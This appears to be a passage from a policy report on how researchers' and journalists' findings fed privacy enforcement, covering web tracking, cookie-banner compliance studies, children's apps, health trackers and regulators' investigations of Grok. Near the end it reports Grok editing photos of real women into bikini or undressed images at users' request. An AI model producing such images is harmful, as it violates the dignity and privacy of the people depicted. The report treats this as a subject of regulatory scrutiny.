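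The penalty was for allegedly misleading users, not for the tracking itself. The FTC charged that Google had told Safari users the browser's default setting had the same effect as opting out of Google's advertising cookie. The FTC could seek a fine because this allegedly broke an October 2011 settlement over Google's social network Buzz, in which Google had agreed not to misrepresent how much control people had over their data. The FTC's case didn't cover the other three companies, although Mayer's evidence of intent was at least as strong for one of them, Vibrant Media, which had named the page containing its form "safari.jsp".

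It is unclear whether Mayer's work led to the penalty. In June 2012 ProPublica reported that Mayer had "scooped" the FTC, which objected to the story but did not say that its own staff had discovered the cookies. In August, on a call about the settlement, the agency's consumer protection chief, David Vladeck, said it had been investigating "well before" anything appeared in print, according to MediaPost's *FTC: Privacy Glitches? We're On It*. Both accounts could be true, because Mayer worked closely with the FTC on other matters and may have told it about the cookies before he told the public. In its announcement, the FTC credited its "staff's investigative work" and didn't name him. Publication did end the practice, about six months before the penalty.

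### Children's apps and what Google knew

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. In 2018 Irwin Reyes and colleagues published a study of nearly 6,000 free Android apps from the children's section of Google's app store. They modified Android to record what personal data each app read and where the app sent it. A co-author describes the results in Egelman (2023), *Informing Future Privacy Enforcement by Examining 20+ Years of COPPA*. Most of the apps appeared to violate the law. About 5% collected contact details or precise locations without a parent's consent, and 40% sent personal data without standard encryption.

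Much of the tracking came from code that developers had taken from advertising and analytics companies. Some of that code had a safeguard for children's apps, but as with consent banners, it was often not switched on. Few developers used the setting correctly. Of 1,280 apps that sent data to Facebook, only 75 marked the user as a child.

*Google Responds to Study Claiming a Majority of Children's Android Apps Potentially Track Kids* (Jenkins, 2018) reports that Google said in April 2018 that it was taking the study "very seriously". In September, New Mexico's attorney general sued Google, several other advertising companies and Tiny Lab, a developer of children's games. MediaPost's *Google Can't Shake New Mexico Suit Over Children's Privacy* reports that the complaint cited the study and alleged that Google had reviewed 84 of Tiny Lab's apps again after hearing from researchers.

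New Mexico's complaint, *New Mexico v. Tiny Lab Productions* (2018), presents results from the state's own forensic tests, not the researchers' recordings, company by company. In one example, the game Fun Kid Racing sent the advertising company AppLovin the phone's identifying codes, its mobile network and the exact second of installation. The installation was on 29 May 2018, several weeks after the study made the news, so the state or its experts had evidently run a new test.

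The study was more useful on the question of what advertising companies knew. COPPA makes an advertising company liable for data from somebody else's app only if it has "actual knowledge" that the app is for children. In April 2020 the judge dismissed the claims against the advertising companies other than Google, because an automatic exchange of data between an app and a server didn't show that they knew. Most of the COPPA claim against Google survived. ZwillGen's *'Tiny' COPPA Case Provides Broad Guidance* (2020) explains that Google had reviewed the apps when Tiny Lab submitted them and again when researchers flagged them, and that a court could infer knowledge from those reviews.

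The researchers had therefore helped create evidence against Google by writing to it. This could discourage other companies from looking into such reports, since a company that never checks can more easily say it didn't know. Egelman wants the law to treat companies as knowing whatever they could learn from the data they already hold. One advertising company said it didn't know it had children's data, though it was receiving that data from developers with names like "GameForKids".

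Google settled New Mexico's children's privacy suits in December 2021. The settlement sent $3.8 million to an initiative for children in the state, according to Axios' *Google settles children's privacy suits brought by New Mexico* (2021). It also required Google to more actively police developers who mislabel children's apps, according to MediaPost's *Google Settles Battle With New Mexico AG By Funding New Children's Privacy Initiative*.

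Campaigners also took the research to the FTC. A coalition led by Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (2019) asked it to investigate how Google marketed children's apps, in a complaint the coalition described as "prompted by several recent academic studies". In 2019 Google began asking developers to declare whether their apps were aimed at children. *Google's teacher approved apps mislead on kids' privacy, activists tell FTC* reports that this followed the complaint, and that the groups later complained again because some apps in the store were still breaking the law.

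The FTC has since brought COPPA cases against the game developer HyperBeard (2020), the advertising company OpenX (2021) and the education company Edmodo (2023). Egelman cites all three as examples of the FTC acting on data collected without parental consent, but doesn't say that the study prompted any of them. He calculates that regulators have brought an average of two COPPA cases a year. At that rate, they would need about 1,500 years to pursue every app in the study that appeared to break the law. He would prefer them to pursue app stores and advertising companies, which are far fewer. He notes that developers worry more about Google or Apple removing their apps than about the FTC.

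### Hospitals and telehealth companies

On 16 June 2022 The Markup reported that 33 of Newsweek's top 100 American hospitals had Meta's tracking code on their appointment pages. When a patient clicked to book, the code sent Meta a record of the click, in some cases with the doctor's name or the condition. Seven health systems also had the code inside the password-protected portals where patients read their records. Several hospitals removed the code before the article appeared because The Markup had contacted them for comment.

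Patients sued Meta the next day, but their lawyers must have already been working on the case. The lawsuit contained its own count of 664 hospital systems and medical providers that used the code, which nobody could have assembled overnight.

In December 2022 the US health department warned hospitals that trackers could violate medical privacy law. In July 2023 the department and the FTC wrote to about 130 hospitals and telehealth companies, citing recent research and news reports among the reasons for concern. Journalism therefore contributed, but we can't tell from the letter how much. The American Hospital Association challenged the department's guidance, and in June 2024 a federal judge struck down the part that covered certain visits to public pages, where a visitor may not be a patient.

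New York's attorney general obtained a $300,000 settlement from NewYork-Presbyterian, one of the 33 hospitals, in December 2023. The hospital had disabled its trackers 18 months earlier, in June 2022, the same month as The Markup's report. The timing suggests that the report prompted the hospital to disable them.

The link between outside findings and regulatory action is firmer for GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs. In February 2020 Consumer Reports found that GoodRx was telling Facebook, Google and others which medicines people looked up. GoodRx apologised and changed its practices within days. Three years later it agreed to pay the FTC $1.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. In announcing the case, the FTC said GoodRx had lacked adequate written policies on sharing data until a consumer watchdog exposed its practices.

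### Meta, Yandex and Android

A phone's browser and its apps are supposed to be separate, so that an app can't learn which websites the user visits. On 3 June 2025, researchers from IMDEA Networks in Spain, Radboud University in the Netherlands and KU Leuven in Belgium revealed that Meta and the Russian company Yandex had found a way around this separation on Android.

Android lets an app listen for messages sent from elsewhere on the same phone, and the Facebook and Instagram apps did this in the background. When the user opened a website containing Meta's tracking code, the code sent the identifier from its cookie to the app, which passed it to Meta along with the logged-in user's identity. This linked a pseudonymous browsing record to a named user. Deleting cookies or browsing in private mode didn't reliably prevent this. Meta had used this method since September 2024, and Yandex had used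 a similar one since 2017.

The researchers crawled 100,000 popular sites from Europe and found Meta's code trying to contact the apps on more than 15,000. On about three-quarters of those sites, it did so before the crawler had given any consent.

Meta stopped the practice on the day of the disclosure. It said it had paused the feature when it became aware of the concerns, and was talking to Google about a "potential miscommunication" over Google's policies. Google, which makes Android, said the behaviour violated its principles. Yandex also stopped, saying the feature collected no sensitive information and only personalised its apps. Makers of several browsers, including Chrome, introduced or prepared technical blocks.

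No regulator is known to have penalised either company for this. A change within hours may have helped users more than a fine several years later. But Meta called the change a pause, and Narayanan and Reisman found that companies often resume a practice once the press loses interest. A technical block in the browser is harder to reverse without people noticing.

### noyb's draft complaints

The Austrian privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, used its results to write complaints, whereas most researchers publish theirs and leave regulators to find them. The group's software scanned websites for suspected violations, such as a missing reject button, a misleading colour scheme or no easy way to withdraw consent. After a lawyer reviewed a site, the software produced a complaint for it.

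On 31 May 2021 noyb sent the companies more than 500 of these complaints as drafts. The first batch covered sites that used OneTrust's consent banners, so noyb could include instructions for changing the relevant settings. Companies had a month to comply. On 10 August noyb filed 422 formal complaints with ten data protection authorities.

noyb's August statement reported that companies had fixed 42% of the violations. This is easy to misread as 42% of the websites. The same statement said that 82% of the companies had not fully complied, so only 18% had fixed everything. The two figures are compatible because most sites had several violations. A company that added a reject button but still made it hard to withdraw consent had fixed one violation, and still received a formal complaint.

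Even so, this was a good result for a single letter. noyb's software made the letters easy to produce, and the instructions made it easy for companies to comply. noyb couldn't fine anyone, but companies could see that it would go to a regulator next. However, the campaign had no comparison group of similar sites that received no letter, so some of the companies might have changed their banners anyway.

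noyb repeated the exercise in 2022 and filed another 226 complaints that August, which brought the total to 648. The authorities had by then formed a task force to agree on a common approach. Its report, in January 2023, gave noyb much of what it wanted on the main point. The vast majority of authorities considered a banner with an accept button but no way to refuse on the same screen to be a violation. A few disagreed, because the ePrivacy Directive doesn't mention a reject button. On colours and contrast, the authorities declined to set a general standard and said they would judge each banner individually. They also declined to require one particular method of withdrawing consent, such as an icon that stays on the screen.

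It is difficult to say what share of the complaints succeeded, because national authorities decide them separately and don't publish every outcome, and a case can end quietly when the site changes its banner. noyb has calculated from official statistics that only 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. That figure covers every kind of privacy case, and a complaint can succeed without a fine.

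### The CNIL's fines

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has imposed the largest cookie fines. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's European headquarters normally leads a case, which for Google and Meta means Ireland. But the cookie rule comes from the older ePrivacy Directive, so the CNIL can enforce it directly against any company that stores cookies on devices in France. This lets it act quickly by European standards. Google challenged the CNIL's jurisdiction after a €100 million fine in December 2020, and France's highest administrative court sided with the CNIL.

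In January 2022 the CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook. Visitors to google.fr, youtube.com and facebook.com could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. On Facebook, the button that completed a refusal was labelled "Accept cookies". The CNIL gave the companies three months to make refusing as easy as accepting, after which they would owe a further €100,000 for each day of delay. Google began adding a "reject all" button that April.

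The CNIL had received complaints about these banners, but it established the facts by visiting the sites itself in 2021. It used outside studies to show that fewer people consent when a banner has a reject button on its first screen. A regulator can't measure that effect on people's behaviour by inspecting one website.

The CNIL issued two more large fines in September 2025. It fined Google €325 million after noyb complained in August 2022 about advertisements that Gmail placed among users' emails without consent. The CNIL also found that people creating a Google account did not give valid consent to advertising cookies. It fined the online retailer Shein €150 million for storing cookies before visitors had chosen whether to accept them, and for continuing to store and read them after visitors clicked "reject all". The CNIL had inspected Shein's site in August 2023. Shein called the fine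 disproportionate and said it would appeal. No outside study is known to have prompted the Shein case, although a crawler could have recorded both violations.

A much smaller fine is more clearly connected to academic research. In December 2019 noyb complained to the CNIL that three French sites, including Vanity Fair's, sent hundreds of advertising companies a signal that visitors had consented when they had refused. noyb found this using Cookie Glasses, a browser extension that displays the stored consent string. Matte, Bielova and Santos had released the extension alongside their study of the same problem.

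The CNIL ordered Vanity Fair's publisher, Condé Nast, to comply in September 2021, and closed the matter in July 2022 after the publisher made changes. The case would have counted as a success if the CNIL had not checked the site again, twice in 2023 and once in February 2025. The CNIL found that the site was still storing cookies before visitors accepted or refused them, and that its refusal mechanism didn't work properly. In November 2025 it fined the publisher €750,000. The original complaint was nearly six years old by then, but the fine rested on what the CNIL recorded in its later checks.

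### California's opt-out cases

The attorney general and the state privacy agency, CalPrivacy, enforce California's privacy law. Both have pursued businesses that made it hard to opt out of the sale or sharing of data, or that ignored people who opted out.

| Date | Business | Amount | Known origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million | Attorney general's check of online retailers |
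| March 2025 | Honda | $632,500 | CalPrivacy's review of connected cars |
| May 2025 | Todd Snyder | $345,000 | Not public |
| July 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million | Attorney general's investigation |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million | A consumer's complaint |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Attorney general's check of streaming services |
| Early 2026 | PlayOn | $1.1 million | Not public |

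The attorney general tested Sephora's website in 2021 and found that it ignored Global Privacy Control (GPC), the browser's opt-out signal. Sephora had 30 days to fix this and didn't. The attorney general also applied the law's broad definition of selling to Sephora, which had given analytics and advertising companies its customers' data in return for services rather than money. Sephora did not admit liability.

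Later cases concerned opt-outs that didn't work properly. For 40 days, the cookie banner at Todd Snyder, a clothing company, disappeared before people could use it. The company blamed its privacy software vendor, but CalPrivacy held Todd Snyder responsible for checking that the banner worked. Honda's website let people accept advertising cookies in one step but required two to refuse them, much like the banners the CNIL had penalized companies for using.

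Disney often applied a customer's opt-out only to the service or device on which they had made it. If someone opted out in Disney+ on a television, Disney could still sell or share their data from a phone, even while they were logged in to the same account. A crawler that visits without logging in would not have detected this. PlayOn, which sells digital tickets for school sports, required students to agree to tracking before they could use their tickets. It referred anyone who wanted to opt out to advertising industry websites instead of providing its own method.

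None of these cases is publicly credited to an outside study. CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) traces the Tractor Supply case to a consumer's complaint, one of more than 10,000 the agency has received since 2023. The report gives the penalty as $1.2 million, but the agency's announcement said $1.35 million. The report also describes a joint investigation of GPC violations that California began with Colorado and Connecticut in September 2025, but it names no research behind the investigation. The agency commented politely on the webXray audit of March 2026 but has brought no case that mentions it.

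Researchers have nevertheless influenced Californian enforcement by going to work for the regulators. Ashkan Soltani supplied the crawl data that helped Mayer find one of the four companies in the Safari case. He later became the FTC's chief technologist, helped create GPC, and was the first executive director of the California privacy agency. The agency's annual report describes a growing team of technologists that includes published authors with doctorates in computer science. Legal complaints don't cite this kind of influence, so a search for studies that led to cases will miss it.

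### Why regulators collect the evidence again

Regulators were once badly equipped for this work. In 2012 an FTC official told ProPublica that "we have some restrictions on the sites we can visit on government computers". According to eCampus News' *How a lone grad student scooped the government* (2012), Edward Felten, then the agency's chief technologist, said it was missing opportunities because it was short of staff. Felten was about to return to Princeton and agreed that he had better technical resources there.

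Several regulators now have their own scanners. In 2013 the CNIL released CookieViz, which displays the cookies and third parties on a site. In 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published the Website Evidence Collector, which crawls a site and saves the cookies, requests and screenshots with a report. In January 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, released a tool that both lawyers and technical staff can use. An inspector can use it to browse a site, label the cookies and generate a report. These tools are free and their code is public, so a company can use them to test its own site.

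They are not very different from the crawlers that researchers use, and a researcher's log may be just as accurate. Regulators still repeat the test, mainly for these reasons:

- **The site may have changed.** A crawl from last spring doesn't show whether the site breaks the law now. A site may also have fixed the problem after the study became public.
- **The company must be able to challenge the evidence.** CNIL inspectors write an official record of each step, and the company can respond to it. An American investigator may have to explain the test to a court. A researcher may have moved to another job or lost the original browser settings.
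- **The legal question may be narrower than the research question.** A crawler can flag a cookie in a few seconds, but a case needs the right company, a visitor in the right place, and proof that no exemption applies.

The repetition adds to the delay, and part of that is unavoidable. Vladeck defended the FTC's long silence about Google by saying the agency needed time to build a case that would "stand up in court". Better records from researchers could shorten the first stage. Narayanan and Reisman proposed storing a crawl's commands in a standard format so that others could rerun the test with one click. A regulator could then confirm a finding the week it appeared and share the exact procedure with the company it was investigating.

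Regulators can also demand evidence that a crawler can't record, such as internal emails about why a site has no reject button. They can use outside findings to help decide what to ask for.

Regulators with their own scanners depend less on outsiders to tell them where to look. The Dutch authority announced in April 2025 that it would monitor 10,000 websites a year, and began by sending warnings to 50 organisations. University crawlers routinely scan 10,000 sites, but in every formal case people must still check the evidence, hear the company's defence and write a decision.

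## Whether websites became more compliant

Regulators have fined or written to only a small share of websites. If enforcement improved the web as a whole, most of the improvement must have come from site owners who heard about someone else's fine or from companies that supply banners to many sites. The two largest European studies of this question reach nearly opposite conclusions.

### Six years of archived banners

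*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, by Yana Dimova and four colleagues, one of whom works at the CNIL, measures past compliance by replaying old copies of web pages. The team took HTTP Archive's copies of 11,364 sites in 30 countries, from 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. When a file was missing, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, another archive. A browser opened each page while a program intercepted its requests and answered them from the archives, so the page loaded much as it had at the time. An extended version of Bouhoula and colleagues' tool then searched each page for a cookie banner.

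The main result covers the 2,479 sites where the tool found a banner throughout the six years. The number offering both an accept and a reject option rose from 73 (2.94%) in September 2018 to 760 (30.66%) in September 2024. Because the sample stayed the same, the rise can't be explained by new sites joining with better banners. But these sites all had a banner within four months of the GDPR taking effect, so they may not be typical.

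The archives also lose many banners. A CMP's banner often depends on a chain of scripts, and if one is missing, the banner never appears. In a manual check of 500 sites, the method caught 53% of the banners a person found. The share of CMP banners it missed grew from 41% in 2018 to 50% in 2024. The losses affected many CMPs, so Dimova and colleagues think the trend is sound. The measured share of banners with a reject option is probably too low, though, because banners from the big CMPs have one more often than banners site owners build themselves.

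To check how much the archive's American addresses mattered, the team crawled 500 sites from both a European and an American address. They detected 74% of the banners from the European address and 65% from the American one. The gap is fairly small because every site in the study has a national domain ending such as .fr, and such sites mostly treat all visitors alike. The gap would distort the trend only if its size had changed over the years.

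### What 23 countries can show

Dimova and colleagues then compared how common reject options were in 23 countries with how active regulators were there. They found 287 cookie cases in a public database run by noyb and noted which authorities had published guidance on banners. In countries with guidance, an average of 38% of banners had a reject option in September 2024, compared with 24% in the others.

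A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two things rise and fall together, from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). It was 0.62 for guidance and 0.42 for the number of cases. Both figures are imprecise because there are so few countries. The 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.82 for guidance and from 0.01 to 0.71 for cases.

Even an exact correlation wouldn't establish the cause. A country whose people care about privacy may have both an active regulator and careful businesses. Countries also affect one another. Slovakia had no recorded cases and no guidance, yet 43% of its banners had a reject option, possibly because of spillover from other countries.

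France provides somewhat better evidence because the order of events is known. Reject options did not become noticeably more common after the CNIL issued its recommendation in 2020, or after the grace period ended in March 2021. They became more common after the CNIL announced sanctions against Google and Facebook in January 2022. Dimova and colleagues report an increase of 16% by March 2022 and a further 22% by September. This fits poorly with the comparison between countries, where guidance was the better predictor. But the French group contained only 81 sites, so the whole rise is about 30 sites at most.

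Across all the countries, growth was fastest between December 2023 and September 2024, when there was no comparable sanction. Dimova and colleagues suggest that European guidelines from October 2023 may have contributed. Google may also have contributed, because in January 2024 it began requiring publishers that show its ads in Europe to use a CMP it had certified. The rule didn't require a reject button, but it gave many site owners a reason to replace their banners.

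### A snapshot with a different conclusion

In August and early September 2024, almost exactly when the archive series ends, Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues crawled up to 10,000 popular sites in each of 31 countries (*A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, 2025). They collected data from 254,148 sites, two-thirds of which had a banner.

A banner counted as minimally compliant if it met three conditions. Its first screen had to offer accept and reject options of similar visual prominence, which software scored from features such as colour and contrast. It could not tick any optional purpose in advance, and it had to let visitors choose between purposes. Only 15% of banners passed, and the most common reason for failing was a missing reject option.

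| Country | Any reject option (Dimova and colleagues) | Reject option on first screen (Nouwens and colleagues) | Minimally compliant (Nouwens and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 61% | 72% | 17% |
| Slovakia | 43% | 55% | 25% |
| Spain | 43% | 58% | 28% |
| France | 42% | 63% | 23% |
| Netherlands | 26% | 43% | 9% |
| Bulgaria | 14% | 20% | 4% |

Denmark has the most reject options in both studies but ranks twelfth in minimal compliance, partly because Danish reject buttons tend to be much less prominent than the accept buttons beside them. A regulator could cite Denmark as a success or a disappointment, depending on which measure it used.

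Nouwens and colleagues found a reject option on 45% of banners, well above the archive study's 31%, even though they looked only at the first screen. The banners missing from the archives may explain part of the gap. Nouwens and colleagues also counted buttons such as "accept only necessary cookies", which made up 27% of the reject options they found.

They then tested what predicts compliance. The choice of consent management platform (CMP) explained 18% of the variance in compliance across sites. Guidance explained 0.8%, and a history of fines had no detectable effect. They concluded that little evidence showed guidance or fines had affected compliance.

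For guidance, the two studies agree more than they appear to. Every site in a country is subject to the same national guidance, so guidance can explain differences between countries but not between two French sites. Most of the variation is between sites in the same country. The countries' compliance rates have a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points, and a yes-or-no outcome with an average of 15% has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85. All the differences between countries therefore make up only

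0.059² ÷ (0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 2.7%

of the total variance. Guidance explains 0.8%, or about 30% of what any national factor could explain. The equivalent figure from the archive study is 0.62², or 38%. In both studies, then, guidance accounts for roughly a third of the differences between countries.

The disagreement over fines is harder to resolve. Nouwens and colleagues recorded only whether a country had a history of fines, so Spain, with 74 cookie cases, counted the same as a country with one. Most of the countries with fines also had guidance, so the two effects are hard to separate. A snapshot also misses effects that cross borders. After the French sanctions, Google changed its banner throughout the EU, and if site owners everywhere had done the same, a comparison between countries in 2024 would show no effect from the fines. Nouwens and colleagues warn in a footnote that their result doesn't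 prove fines are ineffective.

### Whether banner suppliers drive change

Nouwens and colleagues found that consent management platforms supplied at least 67% of banners, with three companies supplying more than a third of those. Compliance varied widely by provider. It was 65% for banners from the shop platform Shopify, 41% for OneTrust, 17% for Usercentrics, 8% for CookieYes and 4% for Osano.

The 18% figure may be somewhat inflated. The regression appears to include all 270,369 sites on the team's lists, and many of those had no banner. A site without a banner can't have a compliant one, so part of the apparent effect of CMPs may come from having a banner at all. The counts for the twenty CMPs that the paper lists individually don't have this problem, and in those counts the choice of CMP still accounts for about 13% of the variance, several times more than all the differences between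 countries.

Dimova and colleagues nevertheless conclude that site owners, not CMPs, were responsible for most of the improvement. Reject options spread similarly on CMP banners and on banners that owners built themselves. If a large CMP had forced the change on its customers, nearly all of its banners should have gained a reject option at about the same time. No major CMP came close to this, and in 2024 55% of Cookiebot banners and 49% of OneTrust banners had a reject option.

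OneTrust is the most revealing case because noyb had singled out its customers. The share of its banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021, shortly before noyb sent its draft complaints, to 47% in December 2022. Dimova and colleagues credit the site owners with the change because noyb had written to them. The French sanctions came in the same period and may explain some of the increase. But this share hardly changed over the next two years, while reject options were spreading quickly elsewhere, which suggests that noyb's campaign had an effect of its own.

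Both conclusions about CMPs can be right. Nouwens and colleagues explain why some sites comply and others don't at a given moment, which can depend heavily on a CMP's default design. Dimova and colleagues ask who changed the banners over time, and a CMP that never improves its defaults contributes nothing to that change. Some of the difference between CMPs may also come from their customers, since site owners who worry about the law may choose a stricter CMP.

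The two teams also agree that regulators should put more pressure on CMPs. So far, CMPs have had little reason to improve. Their customers usually want visitors to accept tracking, and some CMPs sell tools for testing which design gets the most consent.

### Whether tracking itself declined

A site can add a reject button without removing any trackers. CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* counts the third-party cookies that sites set before visitors made any choice. Between January 2021 and August 2022, the share of sites that set more than six fell from 24% to 12%, and the share that set none rose from 20% to 29%. This is a real change in conduct, although the CNIL was evaluating its own programme, and some sites may have moved to first-party cookies or server-side tracking, which this count would miss.

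*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) compared countries instead of years. In January 2025, the researchers visited the same globally popular sites from computers in ten countries, without clicking on the banners, and counted the advertising, analytics and social media domains each site contacted. The 420 sites that loaded everywhere contacted an average of 4.2 such domains when visited from Germany and 5.3 from Spain, but 11.2 from Australia and 11.7 from California. Visitors from the two EU countries encountered about half as many trackers as visitors from the other eight.

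Help Net Security popularised the study under the headline *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*, which goes further than the study's evidence. The only countries that Yu and colleagues rated as having high enforcement, Germany and Spain, were also the only EU countries in the sample. The study therefore can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of the GDPR itself, and it has no example of the GDPR going unenforced. Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa have laws that require consent but little enforcement, and visitors there did encounter more trackers. But popular sites in South Korea, where Yu and colleagues rated enforcement as medium, contacted about as few trackers on average as popular Spanish sites, even though hardly any of the Korean sites had a banner. The researchers say they found a correlation and can't show what caused it.

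The British case comes closer to a test of enforcement because the regulator contacted individual sites and then rechecked them. In January 2025 the ICO (2025), Britain's data protection authority, announced that it had assessed the country's top 200 websites and raised concerns with 134 of them. It then extended the programme to the top 1,000. According to Bitdefender's *Accept All Cookies?*, the ICO tested whether a site set advertising cookies before the visitor made a choice and whether rejecting them was as easy as accepting them.

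By December, 979 of the 1,000 sites had passed. The ICO (2025) said that 564 of them had failed at first and improved after it contacted them. That means 585 sites initially failed and 96% of those fixed the problem, although the ICO issued only 17 preliminary enforcement notices. By comparison, 18% of companies fixed everything after receiving noyb's drafts. The ICO was assessing its own campaign and had no comparison group, but such a large change in less than a year is unlikely to be a coincidence. These results don't show that the millions of sites that received no letter changed.

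### California's opt-out signal

Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, crawled 11,708 sites three times from a Los Angeles address. They sent each site a GPC signal, then read its "privacy strings", the codes and files that record whether a visitor has opted out or whether the site supports GPC.

| | December 2023 | February 2024 | April 2024 |
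|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that appeared to sell or share data | 9,578 | 9,689 | 9,760 |
| Of these, sites with a privacy string | 3,226 | 3,402 | 3,566 |
| Sites whose strings all showed an opt-out | 1,411 | 1,473 | 1,620 |
| As a share of sites with a string | 44% | 43% | 45% |
| As a share of all sites that appeared to sell or share | 15% | 15% | 17% |

The series of 44%, 43% and 45% looks flat partly because more sites were adopting the strings. The number of sites that recorded an opt-out rose 15% in four months. But about two-thirds of the sites that appeared to sell or share data had no string, so the crawler couldn't tell whether they honoured the signal. Some of them may be too small for the law to cover.

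A few publishers can change these percentages by themselves. Lee Enterprises owns 41 newspaper sites that ignored the signal in December, honoured it in February and ignored it again in April. These sites made up more than one percentage point of the February total. Another company, Raptive, had put its GPC code in the wrong file, so the code ran too late on a new visitor's first page. Raptive fixed this after the researchers reported it. The fix covered 192 sites in the sample and would have raised the April opt-out rate for one type of string from 15% to 36%.

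*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes compliance with GPC as "improving steadily, albeit slowly". That may be true over a longer period, but three crawls in four months are too few to show it. The strings also record only the signal a site sends its partners, and Aziz and Wilson found in late 2025 that almost no sites stopped loading items from advertising companies after an opt-out.

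### How reject buttons spread while tracking continues

Anyone can see whether a website has a reject button, and the owner can often add one by changing a setting in the CMP. Making the button work takes more effort, because somebody has to label the tracking scripts, including each new one the marketing department adds. An owner who fears a complaint may well add the button without making it work.

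Money also affects whether sites comply. In four user studies that Nouwens and colleagues cite, removing the reject button from the first screen raised acceptance by 13 to 30 percentage points. An owner who adds the button can therefore expect fewer people to accept. But if the trackers run regardless of the answer, the site loses much less data than the drop in acceptance suggests.

Suppose the archive study's figures held for all banners, and 65% of sites with a reject button still tracked visitors who used it, as Bouhoula and colleagues' crawl suggests. The share of banners with a reject option would have risen from 3% to 31%, but the share with one that stopped tracking would have risen only from 1% to 11%.

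Site owners can also respond to a rule about design by switching designs. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) finds that most sites comply quickly once a ruling rejects a type of banner. It also finds "cookie paywalls", which typically make visitors accept tracking or pay, on 6.3% of EU websites, compared with 0.7% in the first study of these paywalls. The two studies used different lists of sites, so the true growth may be smaller.

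### Whether AI suppliers offer a similar point of pressure

Many companies build AI products on models they rent from a few suppliers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A regulator or campaigner who persuades one supplier to fix a fault could improve thousands of products, much as Raptive's correction reached 192 sites.

In one respect, AI suppliers are a better target than CMPs. A CMP provides the banner, but the site's owner decides which trackers to load and whether the banner controls them. An AI supplier provides the model that generates the text or image, so training the model to refuse to undress people in photographs changes what the product does. The EU's AI Act also places duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models, whereas cookie regulators have mostly pursued site owners.

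But customers can weaken a supplier's safeguards by adding their own instructions or training the model further, much as site owners can reconfigure a CMP. Some customers use downloaded copies of a model, which the developer can't withdraw or correct. Suppliers may also hesitate to impose strict defaults if customers can move to a more permissive competitor.

Testers could adapt Nouwens and colleagues' method to measure how much the supplier matters. They would send the same requests to a few hundred AI products, group the products by underlying model, and calculate how much of the variation in failures the model explains. If the model explains most of the variation, pressure on suppliers is likely to work, but if products built on the same model fail at very different rates, the companies that configure them matter more. A crawler can usually identify a CMP from the code on the page, but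 many AI products don't reveal which model they use, so testers might first need to get that information from the companies or a regulator.

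## What regulators did with outside findings on AI

At the start of 2026, Grok was publicly posting its pictures of undressed women on X, so people could find them without a crawler. Regulators opened investigations within weeks, much sooner than in most tracking cases. Eleven months later, the two largest were still open.

### Four investigations in seven weeks

On 2 January 2026 Reuters reported that in ten minutes its journalists had seen 102 attempts by X users to have Grok edit photographs to put people in bikinis, and that Grok had fully complied with at least 21. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors the same day, and women whose pictures Grok had altered were speaking to the press. On 5 January Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and online safety in Britain, contacted X and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline, and Ofcom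 (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

By then, X had restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Late on 14 January, xAI also limited image editing for all Grok users (Muvija M, 2026, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*). Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open.

Three more investigations followed. The European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, so national regulators can no longer pursue the same suspected breaches, according to the law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Data protection law is separate, so the British and Irish authorities could still act on the use of people's photographs.

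| Regulator | Opened | Target | What it said prompted the case | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | X | "Widespread reports" about Grok | Open, narrowed in October |
| European Commission | 26 January | X | Risks that "seem to have materialised" | Open |
| ICO, Britain | 3 February | X and xAI | Reports of sexual images of real people | No known decision |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | 17 February | X | Media reports | No known decision |

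None of the four publicly credited a measurement. The two largest counts of Grok's images, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and The New York Times, appeared on 22 January, ten days after Ofcom opened its case and four days before the Commission acted. They could have influenced the Commission, but the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) names no study. The Commission had also already ordered X on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok.

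The clearest link between outside findings and a regulator's action is in California. When the state's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January, he cited an analysis of 20,000 images from the Christmas period, more than half of which showed people in minimal clothing. Those are the figures from Bouchaud's study for AI Forensics. Two days later he ordered xAI to stop producing such images.

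Ofcom does credit outside evidence in other cases. In May 2026 it accepted commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist posts, and Ofcom (2026) named eight organisations that had supplied evidence, including CCDH. Finding illegal posts scattered among millions takes time and expertise, so regulators need more help with it. Grok's images were easy to find, and the counts mainly showed how many there were. The scale may matter more at the end of the investigations than it did at the start, because regulators have to judge whether X's safeguards were adequate.

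### What Ofcom tested, and what it couldn't investigate

Like the CNIL with cookie banners, Ofcom collected its own evidence. Its *Transparency notice* (2023), which it has updated many times, describes research on X and on Grok's account there in February and March 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, calls this a behavioural audit. The researchers used accounts that Ofcom managed. For a separate check of several platforms from summer 2026, the notice lets Ofcom use accounts "not attributable to Ofcom", which would make it harder for a company to treat the regulator's tests differently.

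Ofcom also planned to send questions to AI models through paid developer interfaces to test whether the models produce content harmful to children. As with the election tests, the results may not match what a child would see in an app.

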